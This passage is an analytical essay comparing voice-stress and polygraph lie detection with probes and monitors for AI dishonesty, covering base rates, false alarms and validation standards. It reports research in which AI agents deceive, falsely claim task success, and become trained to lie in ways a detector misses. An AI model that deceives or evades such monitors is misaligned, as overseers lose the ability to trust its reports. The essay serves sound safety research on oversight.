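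Allianz's fraud director linked the increase to application fraud in particular, according to Insurance Post's *Allianz UK uncovers £93m in insurance fraud*. Allianz never said that the software found the £92.6 million of fraud. In the second half of 2025, the insurer found about £81 million, compared with £88 million a year earlier. These figures come from subtracting the first half of each year from the annual totals in Insurance Age's *Allianz UK prevents almost £174m in fraud in 2025 record*. The amount of fraud an insurer finds depends on how much people attempt and how hard the insurer looks, so neither the earlier rise nor this fall shows whether the software worked.

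Other insurers' results are more directly related to the software. In an interview with The Broker News, Clearspeed said that Allianz UK settled 59 percent more claims immediately and saved 36 percent more per claim on fraud. Acorn Group, a British insurer, settles genuine claims 26 percent faster, according to a Clearspeed press release. The software may well have made these improvements possible, but an insurer could also pay claims faster by choosing some at random and skipping the usual checks. To show that the software identifies genuine claims, the insurer would need to investigate a random sample of the fast-tracked claims and report how many were fraudulent.

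Insurers also count abandoned claims as successes. Clearspeed reports that customers of Zego, a motor insurer, abandoned ten times as many claims after it introduced the questions, "suggesting suspicious activity", and that Zego saved an average of £550 per claim. Clearspeed also reports, in a customer story, that Zurich UK saw more withdrawn claims and more referrals to its fraud team. Some of the people who dropped their claims were probably dishonest and feared discovery. Others may have been honest but disliked the test or decided that a small claim wasn't worth the trouble. The insurer saves money either way, so its savings don't show how many were dishonest. Referrals aren't confirmed frauds either, and a detector that flagged everyone would produce the most referrals.

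Clearspeed says its software only sorts cases for people to review. Its chief executive, Alex Martin, told Deutsche Bank that the company would never recommend acting on the risk assessment alone. This is a sensible safeguard for people the software flags, since a reviewer may clear them, but it doesn't help catch liars the software clears, who get less scrutiny than before. In Afghanistan, low-scoring recruits could go through the process much faster unless something else counted against them.

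The voice test isn't fully voluntary, even with human review. In Insurance Times' *Manjit Rana*, a Clearspeed executive compared it to a metal detector. Customers can refuse to submit a recording, but the insurer can then investigate them further for refusing. This is milder than dismissing a prisoner's complaint, but it could still affect people who can't easily speak or don't trust the technology.

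### How claims escape testing

Vendors have often described their products in ways that make failure hard to define. NITV advertises accuracy in catching liars but told a court that the CVSA measures stress. Clearspeed says in its FAQ that it "does not measure truthfulness or detect deception", but the company's own website index describes a product for drug screening interviews that will "Flag deception and elevated risk". If a flagged person turns out to be honest, a company can reply that it reported only stress or risk.

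Calling the output a risk score doesn't prevent a buyer from testing it. If the score works, people with high scores should turn out to have lied or committed fraud more often than people with low scores, and a buyer can measure the difference. Clearspeed assesses risk separately for each question, so a buyer could also check whether the flagged answer was the false one.

Secrecy is a more effective obstacle. In 1998, a police department in Canastota, New York, asked about buying the CVSA. According to a reply quoted by AntiPolygraph.org, NITV required the police chief to promise that only the department's trained examiners would use or have access to the device. The promise specifically excluded Rome Lab, the Air Force laboratory then studying voice stress analysis. NITV later used its website to promote the favourable study from the same laboratory.

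Vendors can also reject any negative result by blaming the procedure. LVA's distributor approved the format of the jail study in Oklahoma but objected to it after the interviews, and vendors commonly say that laboratory lies don't carry enough risk. Such objections can be reasonable, but they are more convincing if the vendor specifies, before the data come in, a test it would accept and a result that would count against the product. Language Log similarly complains that outsiders can't test a secret method without buying the product and taking the company's training, and that the company can still say afterward that they used it incorrectly.

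Nemesysco, which makes LVA, threatened its critics with legal action. It complained to the publisher of the article in which Eriksson and Lacerda had called such devices charlatanry. In December 2008 the publisher announced that it would no longer offer the article electronically and had agreed to print a letter from the company. The publisher conceded that the company should have had a chance to comment before publication. Its notice reported the company's allegation of inaccuracies but did not identify any errors in the technical analysis.

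Practical Ethics' *Lies, libel and layered voice analysis* adds that Nemesysco warned the two researchers that it might sue if they kept writing about the subject. The company was Israeli and the researchers worked in Sweden, but their publisher was British, and British law then required publishers to prove that disputed statements were true. Even a publisher who expected to win faced a long, expensive case. The post concedes that a passage about the company and its owner came close to a personal attack. But anyone could check the technical criticism against the published patent it was based on, and 25 British councils were using the system to look for benefit fraud. Copies of the article soon circulated online, so the threat probably drew more attention to it.

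### Developers' claims for AI detectors

AI researchers have also changed the definition of what they detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues narrowed the target to falsehoods told knowingly, which makes a detector's mistakes easier to identify, unlike calling a lie "risk", which hides them. A buyer told only that a probe detects dishonesty could still wrongly assume that it would catch true but misleading statements.

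The resemblance is closer in how developers explain failures. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggested that some of the false denials their probe missed might not have been lies, much as LVA's distributor had said of the statements in the Florida experiment. Either explanation could be right. But Hollinsworth and colleagues published the missed cases and looked for other evidence of what the models believed, while the distributor and the university team never agreed on a test.

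Secrecy is a bigger concern with the monitors that AI companies run on their own systems, because outsiders usually can't retest those monitors. If a company reported only how many problems its monitor had found, that number would have the same weakness as Allianz's £92.6 million.

The published research on probes shows no sign of contracts that forbid outside testing or of legal threats against critics, and it doesn't offer customer testimonials in place of error rates. But most of these probes are still research tools. A company that used a probe to show that its own model was honest would benefit if the probe raised few alarms, and would have less reason than an outside researcher to look for lies the probe missed.

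## What base rates do to a detector's alarms

A company that monitors its AI agents mostly sees the alarms, and it needs to know how many of them are real. That depends on how common lies are, as well as on the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate.

### From error rates to predictive value

Suppose a detector scores $N$ cases and a share $b$ of them are lies. It flags a share $s$ of the $Nb$ lies, which gives $sNb$ correct flags. It also flags a share $f$ of the $N(1-b)$ honest cases, which gives $fN(1-b)$ false alarms. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and $N$ cancels:

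$$\text{PPV} = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

The number of false alarms for each correct flag is

$$\frac{f}{s} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

Only the first of these two fractions depends on the detector. The second depends on whom or what the user decides to test.

In the pooled CVSA results that Damphousse and colleagues published from the Oklahoma jail, 81 of 844 answers were lies, so $b$ was 9.6 percent. With a sensitivity of 19.8 percent and a false positive rate of 10.2 percent, the formula gives a predictive value of 17 percent, which matches the 16 correct flags out of 94. That is poor, but random flags would have been right only 9.6 percent of the time. A flag is informative only if the predictive value exceeds the base rate, which happens exactly when $s > f$.

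After the number of correct flags is corrected from 16 to 7, 8.2 percent of the flags (7 of 85) were right. Since 8.6 percent of all the answers were lies, a flagged answer was no more likely to be a lie than one picked at random. LVA's new operators did best, with 10 correct flags out of 42 (24 percent) at a base rate of 9 percent.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an AUROC of 0.90, which is higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve. In its full report, it also applied the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

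| Threshold | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Flags that are right | Guilty suspects flagged | Innocent suspects flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of liars | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 800 of 5,000 | 83% |
| Set to catch 20% of liars | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 1,000 of 5,000 | 19 of 5,000 | 98% |

At the first threshold, investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for every spy they found. At the second, only 41 people fail and the test classifies over 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass.

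Passing the stricter version is also very weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Of the 9,959 employees who pass, 8 are spies, or 0.08 percent, compared with 0.10 percent before anyone took the test. Yet the National Research Council believed, after talking to officials at several agencies, that many of them regarded a person who passed as cleared.

When the base rate falls from one in two to one in 1,000, the fraction $(1-b)/b$ rises from 1 to 999, so the number of false alarms per correct flag grows 999-fold. Better accuracy or a different threshold can seldom offset an increase that large. The committee assumed bell curves to calculate the table's figures and warned readers not to take the exact values literally, but it expected the orders of magnitude to hold for any plausible test.

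### One lie in a thousand

In the best matched test of a probe, two models gave the same denial and only one was lying. The probe had a sensitivity of 94 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent. If those rates held everywhere, its predictive value would be as follows.

| Share of statements that are lies | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
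| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

Take the fourth row. A million statements contain 1,000 lies, of which the probe flags 940. It also flags 29,970 of the 999,000 honest statements, so about 3 percent of its flags are right. For half of them to be right, false alarms can't outnumber correct flags, which requires

$$f = \frac{sb}{1-b} = \frac{0.94 \times 0.001}{0.999} \approx 0.09\%$$

This is about a thirtieth of the probe's rate. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01 percent.

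A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also lowers sensitivity. When Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their EFC probe on Qwen's long agent tasks in SHADE-Arena, it flagged 94 percent of side-task steps at a false positive rate of 5 percent, 83 percent at 2 percent and 73 percent at 1 percent. If one step in 1,000 were a side-task step, the predictive value would rise from 1.8 to 4.0 to 6.8 percent. Even at the strictest threshold, the false positive rate is more than ten times too high for half the flags to be right.

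The formula also needs the detector's sensitivity to the lies that actually occur. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a probe to watch for lies while models learned from preference data. The probe separated lies that the researchers had prompted from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at the threshold in use it flagged only 9 percent of the spontaneous lies of a small Llama model and 2 percent of those of a larger one. The paper doesn't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Either way, at a sensitivity of 9 percent, a false positive rate of 3 percent and a rate of one lie in 1,000, three flags in 1,000 would be right.

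### Many turns, many chances

A detector that scores every turn of an agent's run can raise a false alarm on any of them. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of honest turns and its errors are independent, the chance that an honest run of 20 turns gets at least one flag is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 33\%$$

To keep this chance at 1 percent, the per-turn rate would have to be about 0.05 percent.

False alarms usually aren't independent, because whatever makes one honest turn look suspicious is often still there on the next. Suppose 5 percent of honest runs involve something harmless, such as a security tool, that sets off the detector on 40 percent of their turns, and the detector never flags the other honest runs. The false alarm rate per turn is still 2 percent, but only about 5 percent of 20-turn honest runs get a flag. At that rate per turn, the share of these runs with a flag could be anywhere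 from 2 percent, if every turn in the affected runs is flagged, to 40 percent, if no run has more than one flag.

Errors clustered mildly in the jail data. The new CVSA operators flagged 10 percent of true answers, and each man answered five questions. Independent errors would have flagged about 42 percent of honest men at least once, but the actual share was 35 percent. For LVA, the expected share was 22 percent and the actual share was 15 percent. Errors clustered much more in the test by Zhang and colleagues, where far fewer honest runs set off the probe than if the errors had been independent.

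Clustering reduces the number of honest runs to review, but it also makes repeated flags weaker evidence. In the security tool example, a flagged run has eight flags on average, which a reviewer could easily mistake for eight separate reasons for suspicion.

Repeated testing also gives a detector more chances to catch a liar, but the extra tests help less if their results aren't independent. At the stricter polygraph threshold, three independent tests would catch a spy 49 percent of the time. The National Research Council judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three such tests in 15 years even if he had made no effort to beat them. A spy who passes because he reacts little to the questions will probably react little the next time.

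Since the clustering is hard to guess, a tester should measure false alarms on whole runs. In *AgentForesight* (2026), language models watched teams of AI agents and tried to spot the step at which a run began to fail. The models were looking for failure rather than lying, but false alarms work the same way in both cases. GPT-4.1 raised an alarm on 86 percent of the safe runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 69 percent, while a small model trained for the task did so on 2.4 percent. *Learn then Bet* (2026) also measures errors by run, and proves limits on how often a monitor will wrongly intervene, given a finite number of runs to learn from. In its coding example, the false positive rate was 13.6 percent of runs, which is far too high for finding something rare.

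### How many honest cases a test needs

A claim that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1 percent requires a large test. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent honest cases is $(1-f)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $f$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

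A tester who sees no false alarms in 300 honest cases can say only that the false alarm rate is probably below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 honest cases if there are no false alarms, about 4,700 if there is one, and about 6,300 if there are two.

A detector's false-alarm rate also has to be well below the target for it to have much chance of passing. A detector with a true rate of exactly 0.1 percent would get through 3,000 honest cases without a false alarm only 5 percent of the time. At 0.03 percent, it would still fail more than half the time.

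The $n$ cases have to be independent, but turns from the same run aren't. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of turns per run and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within a run. With 20 turns per run and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 turns give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

By this standard, even the largest tests of probes are small. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for Qwen's SHADE-Arena runs on 16,896 honest steps. A threshold that flagged 0.1 percent of those steps would depend on the 17 highest-scoring ones, which might all come from a few runs. Each agent completed 350 fully honest runs across 14 scenarios. If a detector had flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would still be 0.9 percent of runs. For BashArena, with 628 honest runs per agent,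 it would be 0.5 percent.

### When a weak first screen is useful

A defender of probes could reply that a flag should prompt a review rather than serve as a verdict. If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, a reviewer who checks statements at random needs about 1,000 checks to find one. A reviewer who checks only the statements flagged by the 94 percent probe needs about 33. So even with a 3 percent predictive value, the probe makes the search about 30 times more efficient, and it takes very little compute to run.

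This is a good argument, and doctors rely on it. A mammogram flags many healthy women, and a biopsy then shows which of the flagged women have cancer. But the National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no equivalent of a biopsy. In the US Department of Energy's screening programme, 85 of the first 2,000 employees needed further testing, and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted to minor lapses such as "pillow talk". Almost everyone with a security clearance has reportedly committed one, so this follow-up could hardly have distinguished a spy from anyone else. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were effectively suspended for years.

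An AI developer is often better placed, because it can check many of an agent's claims against logs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that declared a task complete when the state of the simulated system showed that it wasn't. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false successes as the best language-model judge. The paper recommends using such classifiers to decide what to review first, and checking the system directly when the stakes are higher. A false claim of success may be an honest mistake, but the same combination of methods would suit lies too.

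The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 90 percent of real lies and wrongly confirms 1 percent of honest statements. Of the probe's 30,910 flags, it would confirm 846 lies and about 300 honest statements, raising the predictive value from 3 to 74 percent. But suppose whatever causes the probe's false alarms often causes errors in the second check too, and it wrongly confirms 20 percent of the honest statements it receives. It would then confirm nearly 6,000 of them, and the predictive value would be 12 percent.

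A second check on an alarm helps less when it shares the first check's errors, and rechecking the same score is the extreme case. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39 and 58 percent of the alarms from several safety monitors came from safe runs. The false alarms often had much the same scores as the true ones, so raising the cutoff wouldn't have removed them without also removing true alarms. A second language model that reads the same transcript may share many of the first one's errors, but a log of what the agent did is much less likely to share them.

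Follow-up can't recover the lies that the first stage missed. The National Research Council called this a dilemma, since a lenient threshold overwhelms the investigators and a strict one lets most spies through. The US Defense Department seemed to have chosen a strict threshold, because only 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3 percent, had produced a significant response or useful information. An AI developer can use the lenient threshold if follow-up is quick and accurate, but not if an expert has to spend an hour on each of the 30,000 flags per million statements.

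Two-stage screening is therefore reasonable if the follow-up relies on independent evidence and the budget is large enough to investigate every flag when the threshold is set to catch most lies. Nobody should penalize a person or shut down a system because of the first flag alone, or relax other precautions because the detector raised no flag.

### Nobody knows how often AI models lie

All of this arithmetic depends on $b$, and the published values for AI models range from zero to well over half. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 in 472 runs, which by the $3/n$ rule is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 percent, or one run in 160. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, the rate of active deception was 50 percent with a neutral prompt and 68 percent when the prompt applied pressure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found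 that false claims of success made up 3 percent of failed runs in a telecoms setting and nearly half in some other settings.

Benchmark designers choose situations in which models are likely to lie, so models probably lie much less often in ordinary work. The clearest sign of how much less comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of sessions, and none of the highest severity. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests.

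Having so few alerts makes human review easy, but it doesn't show that misbehaviour is rare. If one session in 1,000 deserved an alert, 20,000 of the 20 million sessions would, and 1,000 alerts could cover at most 5 percent of them. Either serious cases are much rarer than that or the monitor misses nearly all of them. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real use, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

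It is tempting to work backwards from the share of cases that a detector flags. If that share is $r$, then $r = sb + f(1-b)$, and so

$$b = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

This works when lies are common. When they're rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, and a small error in the false positive rate $f$ can shift the estimate of $b$ by more than $b$ itself. With the 94 percent probe, an error of half a percentage point in $f$ shifts the estimate by 0.55 points, more than five times the true rate of one in 1,000.

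The National Research Council faced the same uncertainty about spies. It noted that base rates in screening are never known but can often be roughly bounded, and it published curves so that readers could try their own assumptions. For the 94 percent probe, a plausible range of one lie in 100 to one in 10,000 gives a predictive value of 24 to 0.3 percent. Even the upper end is too low for anyone to act on a flag alone.

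Users can also raise the base rate by choosing what to test. An auditor might run the probe only on reports that follow a tool error or a missed deadline, where agents have more reason to mislead. If one in ten of those reports is false, 78 percent of the flags will be right. But the probe will then miss any lie told when everything seemed to be going well.

For a hidden goal, the base rate $b$ is instead the developer's own estimate of the chance that the model has such a goal, because a developer auditing one new model isn't sampling from a population of models. Starting from 1 percent, a flag from the 94 percent probe would raise the estimate to 24 percent. Asking the same model the question a thousand more times would add much less evidence than the formula implies, because if the probe is wrong about that model once, it will probably be wrong in the same way again.

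## How people and models change when they are tested

People can change how often they lie once they learn that a detector is in use. A model's rate of lying can also change when a developer uses a detector to train it. In both cases the detector affects the behaviour it is supposed to measure, which makes its accuracy harder to interpret.

### Fewer lies in the jail

During the Oklahoma jail study by Damphousse and colleagues, the interviewers began to worry that the arrestees weren't lying enough. The men knew that a computer program was checking their voices. In late 2003, researchers had run a similar survey in the same jail without a voice test. Of the 122 men in that survey who tested positive for at least one drug, 49 (40.2 percent) had denied all recent drug use. In the 2006 voice study, only 30 of 215 (14.0 percent) did.

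People answer more truthfully when they think a machine can expose their lies, whether or not it can. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect. The voice products had flagged liars hardly more often than honest men, so if they made the men more honest, it was because the men believed the products worked.

Chance can't explain the difference, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 36 percentage points. But the men weren't randomly assigned to the two surveys, and more than two years separated the groups. The earlier interview also took 20 minutes, while the later one took five, according to the National Institute of Justice. Damphousse and colleagues argue that a longer interview should have built rapport and made the men more honest. But it could also have made them impatient, especially if admitting to using a drug led to more questions.

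Other differences between the surveys are less of a problem. The researchers considered the hallway where they held the earlier interviews more private than the room they used in 2006, where a guard stood in the doorway, and that privacy should have encouraged honesty. Both groups knew that a urine test would follow, although this makes it a little surprising that a voice test had so much further effect.

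The change varied a lot from drug to drug.

| Drug | Users who denied it, 2003 survey | Users who denied it, 2006 voice study |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 33% | 11% |
| Cocaine | 52% | 46% |
| Methamphetamine | 62% | 40% |
| PCP | 100% | 56% |

The drop for cocaine could easily be due to chance. The headline figure of 14 percent also understates how many men lied, because it counts a man as truthful if he admitted to using any drug, even if he lied about another. Forty men falsely denied using cocaine, but the headline figure counts only 30 liars.

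### Experiments with fake lie detectors

Better evidence comes from experiments that compare people who believe a device can detect their lies with people who answer the same questions without one. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley (1993), in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity...*, combined 15 reports of such comparisons. Overall, more people admitted to smoking regularly if they expected a breath or saliva sample to reveal it, but several of the studies found no difference. The size of the effect depended partly on how the researchers presented the procedure. Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research*, found a reliable average effect across 31 studies on a range of topics. The effect was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show.

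The results for alcohol and drugs are mixed. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* cites a meta-analysis in which the procedure did not improve reports of drinking or marijuana use, and reports that the procedure has generally failed with adolescents. But a later study got more admissions of alcohol and illegal drug use. In another, pregnant women randomly assigned to the procedure were nearly twice as likely to report drinking.

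The effect is therefore real but unreliable. In the jail, denials of marijuana use fell by two thirds, but marijuana is one of the substances for which the meta-analysis found no benefit. This is a reason to suspect that something besides the voice test contributed to the drop.

*Unraveling honest responding* (2026) describes an experiment by Ward and King whose design would have helped in the jail. All the participants wore sensors on the cheek and wrist, connected to a machine that lit up. The experimenter told one group that the sensors measured muscle activity and the other that they detected muscle movements associated with deception. Because everyone wore the same equipment, a difference in the answers could be attributed to what people believed about it.

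### How deterrence can look like accuracy

Suppose an agency has a device that flags one statement in five at random. It uses the device to check 1,000 statements, of which 100 would normally be lies. When the agency announces that it has a lie detector, lying falls by 65 percent, about as much as in the jail's headline figures.

| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
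| Lies told | 100 | 35 |
| Lies flagged | 20 | 7 |
| Honest statements flagged | 180 | 193 |
| Cleared statements that are honest | 90% | 96.5% |
| Flags that are right | 10% | 3.5% |

The agency could truthfully report that lying fell by 65 percent and that 96.5 percent of the statements its device cleared were honest. Both figures would be the same if the device were an empty box. An insurer's savings after it introduces a voice test likewise don't show that the test can detect lies.

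Deterrence also makes the flags of a detector that works less reliable, because it lowers the share of statements that are lies. If one statement in ten is a lie, a detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent is right in 64 percent of its flags. After the same 65 percent fall in lying, it is right in only 37 percent.

Police experience is misleading in a similar way. According to Damphousse and colleagues, officers who say that voice stress analysis "works" generally mean that suspects confessed after hearing that the computer had caught them lying. To find out whether the analysis itself helped, police would have to compare it with a dummy device that suspects believed in equally.

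Some agencies might be satisfied with deterrence alone, but it lasts only as long as people believe the device works. The National Institute of Justice warned that the deterrent effect might fade as word of the programs' inaccuracy spread. A fraudster who has read the research has no reason to be deterred, so the people who keep lying may be the best prepared. An agency that relies on deterrence also has a motive to exaggerate the device's accuracy and keep poor test results quiet.

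A false result can seriously harm an innocent suspect who believes in the machine. Unlike a guilty suspect, he can't respond by starting to tell the truth, because he already has, and he may start to doubt his own memory, as Michael Crowe did. Damphousse and colleagues mention several prominent cases in which suspects apparently confessed to crimes they hadn't committed because they believed the software and concluded they must have forgotten.

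### Training a model with a lie detector

A probe can't deter a model that has no information about it, but the model's behaviour does change when developers use the probe's results in training. Chatbots usually go through preference learning, in which raters choose between pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters who can't recognize a lie may prefer it to the truth.

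Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when raters have a lie detector to help them. They used language models to create 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the facts. They trained a probe on 5 percent of the examples and used it to label the rest. Simulated raters valued an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. The probability that a rater chose the truth was

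$$P(\text{truth}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}$$

where $R_t$ is the value of the truthful answer and $R_d$ the value of the deceptive one. As *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the work, explains, raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73 percent of the time, and the truth to a detected lie 88 percent of the time.

Cundy and Gleave trained small Llama models on these preferences. Some became mostly honest, and others lied in most of their answers. The table gives three examples, each tested on 100 questions.

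| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The detector's sensitivity made the biggest difference. With GRPO, models lied in less than 25 percent of their answers if the detector caught more than 80 percent of lies, but in over 85 percent if it caught only 60 to 70 percent. A sensitive detector leaves few undetected lies in the training data, so the model has few examples from which to learn that they earn the highest reward.

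How much a model could explore during training also affected how often it lied. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces the ones that score well, so the model can discover new kinds of high-reward answers. DPO learns only from the pairs already in the dataset. Models trained with DPO lied about half as often on average as those trained with GRPO, and in less than 25 percent of answers at realistic levels of sensitivity.

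The last factor was a limit on how far the model could drift from its original behaviour. GRPO maximizes

$$J = R - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the model's output probabilities $\pi$ differ from the original ones $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that difference. With a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 reduced deceptive answers from as much as 95 percent to as little as 25 percent. With a detector that caught about 91 percent, $\beta$ made much less difference. The limit helps only if the original model is honest, as these models mostly were.

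A worthless voice analyzer can make people more honest if it has a good reputation, which is known as the bogus pipeline effect. Training doesn't reproduce this effect, because a detector changes the training labels only when it flags something.

The detector was not responsible for all the lying, since the simulated raters rewarded undetected lies, but it did influence which lies remained after training. Models that still lied after training almost always did so without triggering the detector at the threshold used in training. In the example with 93 percent deceptive answers, many of the lies still scored higher than honest answers. Lowering the threshold could have caught them, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

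Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90 percent of the relevant lies. This is hard to establish in advance, because a probe that does very well on prompted lies can still miss most spontaneous ones, as happened in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. The 90 percent figure comes from one artificial dataset with simulated raters, so the safe level could differ for a larger model.

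### What happened to probes in 2026

Work from 2026 is more encouraging about training with probes, with some reservations. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers in Zurich and Tübingen trained models to be less harmful, using probe scores as the main training signal. When they kept the probes fixed, the probes soon stopped registering harmfulness, although the models kept giving harmful answers. Harmful answers became much less common when the researchers updated the probes after every training step.

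The researchers also used updated probes to train a Qwen model to be more honest. Its honesty score on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the version of each model with the highest MASK score among those that kept at least 95 percent of their general ability.

New probes fitted to the trained models still distinguished honest from dishonest examples with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training. This is good evidence that training hadn't erased the distinction from the models' activations. But the examples came from the same collection of instructed lies that the researchers used to fit the probes, so this doesn't establish that a new probe would catch the lies the trained models still told on MASK.

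*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model may not know are false. During training, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model. The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer in the first place, and the rest came from the model correcting or retracting claims that other probes had flagged. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations, but the paper acknowledges that further training might change this.

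*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that a probe stays largely reliable if training uses its score without passing a gradient through it, so that training can't directly calculate which changes to the activations would lower the score. This may well help, as may running the probe on a frozen model. But Cundy and Gleave's setup included both, and when the detector was weak, training still produced models whose lies it missed.

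Further training can make a probe less accurate even if the training doesn't use the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe, though not a lie detector, while a model was trained on a coding reward. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each stage recovered about half of the loss, leaving the score at 0.792. A developer who validates a probe and then trains the model further would therefore need to test the probe again.

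### Keeping one detector for testing

Many AI safety researchers want developers to keep tools that read a model's activations out of training, so that the tools remain an independent test. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, argued against treating this as a ban on research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He wrote that all training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that whether activations are an especially dangerous measure is an empirical question. He also pointed out that nobody yet had a lie detector he trusted, so it wasn't clear how much there was to protect.

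One commenter replied that it is crucial to have a detector that training hasn't touched. If a developer trains against a model's activations and the warning signs disappear, the model may have improved or the detector may have stopped working. The commenter also worried that companies would assume a useful technique was safe until somebody proved otherwise. Nanda answered that if one kind of probe breaks, another kind may still work.

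Nanda worried more about updating probes throughout training than about using a fixed one, because he thought repeated updates might eventually make the model hard to probe at all. The Zurich and Tübingen results have not shown this so far, but they come from small models and limited training. Even if he is right that a new probe can often replace a broken one, someone still has to test the new probe on the trained model.

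Both sides' arguments are compatible with using one detector in training and reserving another for testing. Cundy and Gleave recommend separate monitoring because their detector's accuracy on the original examples was little help in predicting how well it would detect the lies of a model trained with it. The reserved detector should differ from the first in more than its threshold, since two probes fitted to the same examples may well miss the same lies.

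Keeping a detector separate from training takes some care, because it can influence a model without ever supplying a training label. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms. That version may be the most honest, or it may tell the lies that the detector is worst at catching. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite numerous incidents in which training unintentionally put pressure on leading models' written reasoning, which many text monitors rely on.

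After training, the reserved detector needs its own test on lies from the model that developers plan to release. Every question in Cundy and Gleave's study came with facts that a judge could check the answer against, so they could tell that their models were deceiving people without setting off the detector.

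## Validation standards for detectors of AI dishonesty

Forensic laboratories and hospitals also use tests whose mistakes can go unnoticed, and both fields have written rules for validating those tests. Most of the rules apply to AI detectors with little change.

### Forensic science: valid in principle, valid in practice

The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reported in 2016 on forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints, bullets, hairs and bite marks. DNA testing had already exposed many wrongful convictions that relied partly on faulty expert testimony. When the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its scientists had matched under a microscope, it found that 11 percent of the matches were between hairs from different people.

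PCAST requires a method to have "foundational validity", meaning that studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It separately requires "validity as applied", meaning that the examiner in a given case can use the method reliably and actually did so. A sound method can still give a wrong answer if a laboratory mixes up two samples.

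Studies of foundational validity must use samples like those in real cases, and enough of them to estimate error rates. People who deal with the examiners must not know the right answers. The researchers must fix their design and analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome, and share their data and software. More than one group must reach similar results. If a method depends on human judgment, PCAST wants researchers to treat the examiner as a black box, which means giving many examiners many cases with known answers and counting the errors. A probe needs the same kind of testing because, although it is a fixed calculation, nobody knows in detail what it responds to.

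PCAST says experts should report the upper 95 percent confidence bound on their error rate, so an examiner who made no false matches in 10 tests has to say that the rate could be as high as 26 percent. They should also exclude inconclusive results when calculating the rate. If 1,000 comparisons produced 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches, the false positive rate would be 1 percent of all comparisons but 100 percent of the conclusive ones.

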